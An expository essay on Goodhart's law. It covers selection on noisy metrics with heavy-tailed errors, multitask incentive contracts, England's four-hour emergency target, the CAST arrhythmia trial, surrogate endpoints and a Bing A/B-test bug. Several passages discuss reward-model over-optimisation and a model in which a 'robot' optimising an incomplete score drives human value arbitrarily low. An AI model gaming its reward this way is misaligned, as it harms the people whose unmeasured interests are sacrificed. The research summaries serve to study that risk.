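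They then replaced the exponential error with a power law. The expected goal rises under light selection, while typical errors are still small enough for the good options to stand out. It then falls sharply, back to the 0.5 it would have been without any selection. During the fall, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, because power-law errors that exceed a high cutoff tend to exceed it by a lot, and by more the higher the cutoff. At a cutoff score of 10, scripts worth 1 need an error of at least 9 to pass, and scripts worth 0 need an error of at least 10. With the power law in the table, errors of at least 9 average 15 and errors of at least 10 average 16.7, so the passing scripts worth 1 have an average score of 16, while those worth 0 have an average score of 16.7.

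El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when the metric's correlation with the goal is close to zero among the top scorers, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* when that correlation is negative, so that further selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi later defined the terms by the goal's eventual value instead of the correlation.

The goal's tail also matters. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal's tail is thicker, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, because enormous scores nearly always come from enormous real value. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation turns negative, though this can require very strong selection. In one plotted example, where the error is much smaller than the goal, harm begins only when selection keeps about one option in four million.

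Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions of these results. Suppose that the goal has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the expected goal rises without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its average without selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that became the paper, explains the difference by how extreme scores arise. With normal distributions, an extreme score usually comes from a fairly good option with a fairly large error, because a value of either one large enough to produce the score alone would be extremely rare. With heavy tails, it usually comes from a huge value of one and an ordinary value of the other.

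A reader of the post objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up where you started is not very bad. The post uses the word in the sense of "catastrophic forgetting", where a model that learns a new task completely loses an old one. The reader is right about the mathematics, though. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting for high scores can waste effort and throw away earlier gains, but on average it can't leave the company with a worse script than picking one at random.

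### How far to select

From these results El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. Don't keep a fraction of the options smaller than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

The right-hand side is the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. The rule is strict. With a correlation of 0.9, the paper's limit is to keep no fewer than the top 49% (the formula gives 48%). With 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any metric of a complicated goal could reach.

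But they mean the rule for errors with thicker tails than a normal distribution, and applying it to normal errors would give up most of the available gain. The best of 1,000 scripts at ρ = 0.9 is expected to be 2.9 standard deviations above average, while the average script in the top half is only 0.7 above. Even for thick tails the rule is rough. With exponential errors, going past the limit wastes effort but does no damage, and in the example with two power laws the rule would stop the selection at one option in 256, long before further selection does harm. With log-normal errors, whose tails are heavy but less so than a power law's, their numerical results suggest that the goal rises, falls and rises again, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. They also ask whether the rule is robust. It is best read as a reason to find out about the tails before selecting hard on a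 metric that "correlates well" with the goal.

### Losing the correlation without losing the goal

When errors are normally distributed, a drop in the correlation between metric and goal does not mean that optimisation has started to do harm. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.9 across all options.

| Options kept | Correlation among them | Their average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0 |
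| Top 10% | 0.65 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.47 | 3.03 |

As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and quality nearly halves among those selected, but their average quality continues to rise. The scores of the top 0.1% are all close together, so most of the remaining differences in quality have nothing to do with the score. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, but a team that ignored height when recruiting would do worse.

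Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They prove that, for normal distributions, the correlation between the metric and the goal among the top scorers goes to zero even when the error depends on the goal, and that the goal rises without limit as long as its variance is larger than the error's. If better options tend to have lower errors, the correlation among the top scorers is weaker than it would be with independent errors, but the expected goal at a given cutoff is higher.

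*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between the metric and the true reward over a moving window, and counts a drift towards zero or below as a sign of Goodhart's law. A clearly negative value is worrying, but a drift towards zero could just mean that the model's outputs have become more alike. The paper's other measure compares how much the metric and the true reward have gained since the start of training. This is closer to what matters, but it can also rise while the true reward is still improving. Both calculations need the true reward, so anyone who can run them could also check directly whether the average true reward has started to fall.

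### Errors that depend on the goal

These results depend heavily on the error being independent of the goal, and real errors often are not. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution. For options within one standard deviation of average, the metric has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other options it is perfectly accurate. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the goal, and the metric is most accurate for the best options. Yet as the cutoff rises, the expected goal value of the options above it falls back to the average.

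Because the metric is accurate for outstanding options, one can reach a cutoff of 6 only if it is truly worth 6, which happens about once in a billion. A mediocre option worth 0 needs only an error of three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740, so nearly everything above the cutoff is mediocre. If the metric had the same noisy error for every option, the average true value of the selected options would rise without limit as the cutoff rose. Making the metric more accurate for only the best options ruins it for selecting the very highest scorers, because mediocre options can still reach the cutoff through a lucky error and the best options no longer can.

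When the error depends on the goal, choosing the highest scorers can give results much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst options have the heaviest error tails. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but the goal's expected value falls without limit as selection gets harder. Dependence can also reverse the usual advice that lighter tails are safer. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and the goal's value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Heavy-tailed error is still a warning sign, but selection can also fail when the error is light-tailed.

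### Beyond the range of past data

So far the relationship between metric and goal has been fixed and known. In practice people estimate it from past cases and then push the metric beyond the range those cases cover. Going from 6 to 8 calls an hour raised the number of problems the call centre fixed per hour from 5.4 to 6.4. A straight line through those two points predicts 9.9 at 15 calls an hour, but the true figure was 3.0. More trials at 6 and 8 calls an hour would have made the company more confident in this prediction without correcting it, even if they had measured those two points perfectly.

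*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an image model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs. It may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background, because it has associated insects with leaves. A critic of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a similar example, in which a smiling face normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than people. The critic is right to doubt that independent noise is a good model of this, because the relationship between smiles and happiness has itself changed. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this extremal Goodhart.

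*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a miniature example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it appears | Goal | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over ordinary outputs, the correlation between metric and goal is about 0.88, yet the highest-scoring output, the third, is the worst of the three. A single random output has an expected goal of 0.74. Taking the highest scorer of five raises this to 0.84, but taking the highest scorer of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because a sample of 100 usually includes the third output and a sample of five usually doesn't. The drop comes from one rare output that the metric overrates, without any heavy tails. Someone who inspected 20 ordinary outputs beforehand would have a two-in-three chance of missing it.

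Using a system can also create conditions that the past data didn't contain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The metric came from a simulation that underestimated how fast the tastes drift, and its correlation with the goal across candidate algorithms was 0.8. Among the 100,000 candidates they drew, the highest result on the goal was 56,539. The candidate with the highest metric score, 61,099, achieved only 986 on the goal. They chose the model and its numbers, so they don't present this as strong evidence about real recommender systems. But it shows that the top scorer can do badly on the goal even when the metric correlates well with the goal across all candidates.

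Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. The first claim is persuasive for ranges where nobody has any data. There is less support for their claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. That claim relies on theorems about particular tails and kinds of dependence, and not knowing which kind of error a system has is no evidence that it has the worst kind. Someone who can't locate the breaking point in advance may still be able to notice it during optimisation, if they can measure the goal throughout.

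### What someone could measure

The most useful check is to pick options from across the range of scores, carefully measure how well each achieves the goal, and plot the average result against the score. Stricter selection still helps where the average keeps rising, but not where it levels off or falls, whatever the cause.

Drug researchers have done this on a large scale. In virtual screening, a program "docks" molecules from a digital library against a protein and scores how well each fits, and chemists then make and test some of the top scorers. A larger library means more optimisation pressure. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* reports on a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme. The researchers tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory and compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, from which 44 had been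 tested. The share of tested molecules that worked was twice as high in the larger screen, and it rose steadily as docking scores improved. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports the same pattern when comparing libraries of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules, though only 34 molecules from the smaller library had been tested.

The very top of the ranking may be different. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that as libraries grow, more of the top-ranked molecules can be artefacts, which score well because of errors in the scoring function. The researchers expect simple precautions to limit this problem. The findings are compatible if a small group of artefacts ranks above a large number of good molecules, but a chemist who tested only the top ten might find mostly artefacts.

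Small tests are also unreliable. In samples drawn from the 1,521 results of the 1.7-billion-molecule screen, the success rate stabilised only once a sample contained several hundred molecules. Screening projects typically test a few dozen.

For options whose goal has been measured, subtracting the goal from the score gives the error. Plotting the errors against the goal can show whether the metric is noisier for mediocre options than for good ones. To judge the tail of the error distribution, statisticians use a Q–Q plot, which compares the sorted errors with those a normal distribution would produce, or the Hill estimator, which estimates the tail's thickness from the largest errors.

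A tail is hard to estimate because a sample rarely contains events from it. If the company checks 300 scripts and finds no enormous errors, such errors could still affect as many as one script in 100 (at the usual 95% confidence). A program that searches a million scripts will probably find errors that occur once in a million, which a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that it is hard to tell whether the error is independent of the goal, and that the available sample is often biased. Measuring the goal only for options that already scored well would cause such a bias.

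If nobody can measure the goal, the distribution of the scores still gives some evidence about the errors, because a light-tailed metric usually has light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used this to examine reward models, which are trained on human or machine judgements to score an AI system's outputs. They plotted one reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text and for 16,000 strings written by a language model. The plots for the random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while the scores for the language model's text looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to matter, but no search could cover more than a tiny part of the possible text.

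If a reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, optimising the reward should keep improving the goal. But earlier experiments on reward models had found over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal. A plot of the scores alone can't show this dependence.

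## When the metric leaves out part of the goal

Measuring more carefully can reduce the error in a score, but it can't account for a part of the goal that nobody measures. Even if the broadband company counts repaired faults perfectly, it still has no measure of whether its agents were polite or explained the bill properly. Agents have limited time, so time spent on the counted part of the job leaves less for the rest.

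The management scholar Steven Kerr made this problem famous in his 1975 paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for publishing. According to Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Kerr put much of the blame on a fascination with "objective" criteria and on too much attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons adds the example of the retailer Sears, whose car-repair shops paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

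Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations, including some that Kerr criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Rewarding one and hoping for the other can then be sensible. But if the two goals compete for the same hours, whether this works depends a lot on how strong the reward is.

### Why a weak bonus can be the best one

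*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can pay a bonus only on what it can measure. For a fixed wage, the worker will willingly work up to a certain number of hours, and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so will divide them as the employer wishes.

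Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and cares about finishing on time, which is easy to measure, and attention to detail, which isn't. Suppose also that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, every hour spent on detail reduces the bonus, so the builder ignores detail and the job is worthless. With a fixed price, the builder works the hours they are happy to work and splits them as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

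This is an extreme case, because any bonus draws all of the builder's effort away from detail. In the more general version, for a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is *B*₁ − *dB*₂, where *B*₁ is what an extra hour of measured work is worth to the employer, *B*₂ is the same for unmeasured work, and *d* is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose measured work is worth £30 an hour and unmeasured work £40. If an extra measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus is £10. If it displaces more than three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is negative. If measured work instead helps unmeasured work, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, *d* is negative and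 the bonus should be more than £30. When the worker dislikes risk, noise in the measure brings the best bonus closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why bonuses are rarer than earlier theory predicted. In American fast-food chains, a franchisee paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A salaried manager who let the restaurant run down wouldn't bear the loss, as a franchisee would, so giving the manager a strong sales bonus would be riskier for the company. This pattern fits their model but doesn't test it.

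They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The broadband company could pay a bonus to a team that only resets passwords, and a fixed wage to the people who trace difficult faults. Where one person has to do both, it may help to hire someone who cares about the poorly measured part. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) extends the model to the selection of managers, and finds that strong incentives on the well-measured part can work for a manager like this.

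Software lacks a builder's willingness to do good work for a fixed price. Shrinking the reward doesn't make a program optimise the metric any less, because a program that picks the highest-scoring option will pick the same one if its designers divide every score by ten. The nearest equivalent to a weak bonus is a weaker search, or one that stops sooner.

### The angle between metric and goal

The economist George Baker showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that paying people on anything other than their employer's real objective generally gives them imperfect incentives, even when they don't mind risk. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), he compared metrics by their risk, which comes from noise, and their distortion, which is a mismatch between the actions that raise the metric and the actions that serve the goal.

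Gibbons gives a simple version. A worker puts efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂ into two tasks. Leaving out noise,

Goal = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

Metric = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂

Each effort costs the worker half its square. A worker who earns a bonus of *b* per point of the metric therefore chooses *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂, splitting effort between the tasks according to their weights in the metric rather than their weights in the goal. If *f* and *g* are drawn as arrows with an angle θ between them, the best bonus rate is the length of *f* divided by the length of *g*, times cos θ. At that rate, the combined benefit to the employer and worker is cos² θ times what it would be with a perfect metric. In the table, both tasks matter equally to the goal.

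| What the metric counts | Angle | Best bonus rate | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks equally | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| Both, the first three times as heavily | 27° | 0.4 | 80% |
| Only the first | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| The first, minus the second | 90° | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the best bonus rate wipes out the benefit, because the extra effort then costs as much as it brings in. The metric that counts only the first task gets a high rate because Gibbons assumes, for simplicity, that effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. If the tasks compete for the same hours, as they do for the builder, the rate should be lower.

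A metric can correlate with the goal and still be a bad one to optimise. A division's profits and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. But a manager paid on this year's profits can raise them by neglecting work that pays off in five years, and that neglect would harm the share price. Gibbons concludes that a metric is good if it leads people to do valuable things, whatever its correlation with the goal.

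*A general test for distortions in performance measures* proposes checking whether a metric's association with the goal changes after an organisation introduces the metric, and reports evidence of distortion in a public-sector organisation. A weaker association is a reason to investigate, but performance on the goal may still be improving. This can happen when a company keeps only its highest-scoring scripts.

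### One hundred units to share

A small example shows how this can help at first and do harm later. Suppose an organisation has 100 units of staff time to divide between two activities. It spends *x* units on the one it measures and *y* units on the one it doesn't. The value of the result is √*x* + √*y*, so each activity has diminishing returns.

| *x* (the metric) | *y* (unmeasured) | Value |
|---|---|---|
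| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The metric is exact and nobody cheats. At 20 units of *x*, moving one more unit across adds about twice as much value as it takes away. The gain and loss are equal at 50, and every move after that lowers the total value by a larger amount than the one before. Going from 50 to 95 lowers it by 2.2, and the last five units lower it by almost as much again.

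A manager who starts at 20 and stops at 50 increases the value. Another who starts at 50 and pushes equally hard only reduces it. A third who goes from 20 to 80 and compares the value before and after finds no difference, and may conclude that the policy had no effect, although it first helped and then hurt. The metric rises throughout in all three cases.

The example also assumes that all 100 units are in use. If ten were idle, with 20 on *x* and 70 on *y*, pressure on *x* could lead to the idle ten being used there, which would raise the value from 12.8 to 13.8 without taking any units from *y*.

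### When the damage has no limit

In the example, the value never falls below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete metric leads to unlimited losses. Their model has a person who cares about several attributes of the world, and a "robot" that optimises a score based on only some of them. It relies on these assumptions:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute, and the score rises with every attribute it includes.
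- Attributes compete for limited resources, so once everything is in use, more of one means less of another.
- Nobody changes the score or stops the robot, which keeps going until the score is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- The possible states that are at least as good as any given level form a *compact* set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction ends up either impossible or worse than that level.

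They prove that under these assumptions, for any level of value to the person, however low, each omitted attribute has a threshold. If the attribute can fall below its threshold, the robot will eventually bring the person down to that level of value or lower. The proof starts from the highest-scoring state among all those better than the chosen level. If some of the omitted attribute is left in that state, the robot can move a little of it into an attribute that counts. This raises the score, so the highest-scoring possible state can't be better than the chosen level. The compactness condition is necessary, because without it a robot could maximise some incomplete score without this guaranteed loss.

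The harm in the example is limited because *y* can't go below zero and having none of it is tolerable. If the value were ln *x* + ln *y*, it would fall without limit as *y* approached zero. So the prediction of unlimited harm applies to things people can't do without, such as food in the story of King Midas, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell retell. The loss may be small for things people would miss but could live without.

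In the paper's example, the designer of a recommender system cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimises.

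The theorem describes where the process ends but not how long the improvement lasts. Few organisations optimise one fixed score forever, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when a small amount of optimisation is safe. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value of a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to produce that increase. Optimising an incomplete score improves things near the starting point if the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and if the robot takes from the other attributes only the resources it uses. In the 100-unit example, *x* meets the first condition below 50 units and fails it above.

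They suggest that people keep updating the score as the sensitivities change. In the example, this would mean no longer rewarding increases in *x* once it reaches 50. But people would have to know the sensitivity of attributes they left out of the score, which they may have left out because they couldn't measure them. The alternative is to forbid the robot to change anything the score omits. That prevents this kind of harm, but when all 100 units are in use it would also prevent the gain from 20 to 50. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state in their model, provided people can always tell which attributes are the most and least sensitive.

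### England's four-hour target

From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. The target covers speed, but not whether the diagnosis was right, the admission was necessary or the patient survived.

Hospitals were under strong pressure to meet the target. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, while the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. Managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. Computer systems alerted staff as patients approached the limit, and one medical student complained that colleagues referred to patients "by their time".

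*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) used records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 to estimate how this affected patients. The study had no control group, because the target applied to every public hospital. It also couldn't compare the years before and after the target was introduced, because nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004.

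The researchers used a method called *bunching*, which economists developed to study taxes. A chart of how long patients stayed has a huge spike just before four hours. The researchers grouped the stays into ten-minute intervals, set aside those between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. They then extended the curve across the gap to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. They chose the upper end of the gap so that the surplus of patients before four hours matched the shortfall afterwards. By this estimate, the target shortened the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those inside the gap. Patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but now left earlier had their stays shortened by an average of 59 minutes.

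Estimating the effect on deaths was harder. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so when some of them leave before the deadline instead of after it, the mix of patients leaving before it changes, even if nobody's treatment does. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that the new mix would have had without the target, and compared it with the actual rate. They had to assume that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to others who would have stayed just as long, which is called a *no-selection assumption*.

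They tested the assumption on characteristics that a deadline can't change. The patients' ages and the share who came by ambulance were as expected. The hurried patients included slightly more women, and their score for past illness was 4% higher. Sicker patients would make the target look less beneficial than it was, so this probably doesn't explain a fall in deaths. Mortality predicted from all these characteristics was also as expected. The test can't rule out unrecorded differences, but staff had little choice over which patients to hurry, since only three or four were typically nearing the deadline at once.

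The method also assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours, and several checks found no sign that it did. But when more patients were close to the deadline, new arrivals likely to need three to four hours waited longer. Staff were moving effort towards the patients who were about to pass the deadline, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

The estimated effects on affected patients were mixed:

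| Outcome | Effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Tests in the emergency department | Up 4.6% |
| Treatments in the emergency department | No clear change |
| Admissions to a ward | Up 12% |
| Procedures and days on a ward | No clear change |
| Payments to hospitals for inpatient care | Up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | Down 14% |
| Deaths within a year | Down 3% |

The extra admissions look like placeholders. Staff moved people to a ward before the deadline, but the patients had no more procedures there than they otherwise would have, and the government paid the hospital for an inpatient stay. Critics of the target had predicted this kind of distortion, yet fewer patients died. The 14% fall is about 0.4 percentage points. The one-year figure is smaller mainly because many more of these patients die over a whole year, with or without the target.

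Shorter waits seem to have saved lives, while the extra admissions don't seem to have done so. Patients with more serious diagnoses had larger reductions in waiting and in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions than at other times but reduced deaths by about as much. Deaths from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, where quick treatment can matter, made up about 70% of the reduction, and deaths from cancer didn't change significantly. If the benefit lasted one year and there were no later costs, each extra year of life cost the government about $43,000.

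In terms of the 100-unit example, English emergency departments seem to have started with too little *x*. Without the deadline, they would have given speed less weight than patients' survival justified. Gruber and colleagues can't tell whether doctors didn't know how much speed mattered or had other priorities. Their comparison holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it shows the deadline's short-run effect, without the staff and technology that hospitals had added since its introduction.

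### Gaming and very long waits

Some of the shorter recorded waits could have been false. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody is adjusting them, and concluded that staff had probably misrecorded fewer than 1% of visits. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which would be odd if the times were easy to change.

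But hospitals can also meet a waiting-time target by making patients wait where the time isn't counted. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described patients in the English health service waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. Under the rules in force by 2022, the clock starts no later than 15 minutes after an ambulance arrives, so hospitals now gain little by doing this. In 2004 Bevan and Hood proposed making assessments less predictable, so that hospitals would have to attend to all their work, just as pupils who haven't seen the exam questions are safest studying the whole syllabus. This would protect the parts of the job that a fixed target leaves out, but hospitals would be more likely to be penalised for bad luck.

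Later evidence also suggests, though less directly, that waiting times matter. In a 2022 study of two years of English records, Jones and colleagues found that patients who waited more than about five hours for admission were more likely to die within 30 days, and that the risk kept rising with longer waits. An earlier study in Ontario had also linked longer waits to higher mortality. Both studies are observational. The English study adjusted for several confounders, but sicker patients may have waited longer for reasons that the records don't contain.

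In December 2021, major emergency departments in England dealt with only about 60% of patients within four hours, far short of the target. Early the next year the health secretary, Sajid Javid, called it "the wrong target" because it distorted clinical decisions. It did distort them, but more pressure on waiting times would probably still have helped patients who were waiting well beyond five hours. The same evidence gives little support for a two-hour limit, which would leave doctors less time to make a diagnosis and more reason to admit people just to meet the limit.

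## When the metric moves and the goal does not

Shorter waits in English emergency departments seem to have saved lives because waiting itself was dangerous. If long waits had only been a sign of a badly run hospital, hurrying patients through would have shortened waits without changing the death rate. Manheim and Garrabrant would class that failure as the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

### Signs and causes

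Suppose the broadband company finds three numbers that go along with working connections. In the table, an arrow means "causes".

| What causes what | Example | What happens if the company pushes the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Metric → goal | Faulty routers replaced → working connections | More connections work |
| Goal → metric | Working connections → five-star reviews | Paying £5 per five-star review buys reviews |
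| Metric ← shared cause → goal | Speed tests run ← technical skill → working connections | Customers run more tests but are no better at fixing routers |

All of these would appear in the company's records as a correlation, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If the company only wants to forecast which customers have working connections, it can use any of the three numbers. The direction of the causal arrows matters once the company tries to change one of the numbers.

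An action can also affect the goal in a way the metric doesn't measure. An engineer who replaces a faulty router might damage the phone line on the way out. Replacing the router was the right repair, but the customer is still worse off.

### The heartbeat drugs

The standard medical example concerns heart attack survivors. Those who have frequent premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US government's heart institute, tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

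According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each began by taking encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 to a drug or a placebo for the main trial, so the comparison included only people whose metric the drugs could improve.

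In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a medical journal editorial, describes the board's surprise at the result. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The deaths break down like this:

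| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

There was about one extra death for every 21 people treated, and most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Moricizine continued into a second trial, CAST-II, which also stopped early. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 given a placebo or no treatment. For the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

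CAST showed that encainide and flecainide harmed these patients overall. It can't establish that the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, although people sometimes take it as proof of this. Suppressing the beats may have helped a little while the drugs did greater harm in another way. The investigators wrote that they didn't know the mechanism.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the existing pharmaceutical database on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of the danger. Heart patients die fairly often anyway, so without a randomised comparison it is hard to tell which deaths a drug caused. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors have since wrongly extended it to quite different heart conditions.

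### What a valid surrogate requires

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome it cares about, such as tumour size in place of survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates in 1989, the year CAST stopped the two drugs. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the true outcome either, and vice versa. Textbooks usually turn this into four criteria:

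- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The encainide and flecainide results meet every criterion except the last. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, those heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs changed the death rate. But treated and untreated patients with equally regular heartbeats were not equally likely to die. If they had been, the drugs would have reduced deaths.

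A drug can fail the last criterion even if it has no side effects at all. Suppose patients come in two types that doctors can't tell apart, in equal numbers, and the drug works only by raising the metric (all figures invented):

| | Drug's effect on the metric | Effect of one point on the goal | Drug's effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Type B | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Average | +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

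The drug raises the metric in everyone, and raising the metric helps on average, but the drug does harm on average because it raises the metric most in the people harmed by the increase. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the *surrogate paradox* as a case where the treatment has a positive average effect on the surrogate (here, the metric) and the surrogate has a positive average effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative average effect on the outcome. It attributes the paradox to a hidden factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as the patient's type does here.

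*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. These conditions are more lenient than Prentice's standard because they allow the treatment to have benefits that don't come through the surrogate, but they guarantee only the direction of the effect, not its size. Checking the third condition also requires measuring the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

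### A bug that made Bing look better

Online companies have the same difficulty with *A/B tests*, in which they show a random group of users a changed version of a product and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Most tests last two weeks or less, but the companies care about what users will do over months or years.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. A bug in the test gave users very poor results, and searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now better than the search results.

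In the long run, a good search engine does attract more searches, so the number of searches is a reasonable sign of quality. But bad results also cause searches, and they do so within minutes. Kohavi and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting the metric into its factors:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

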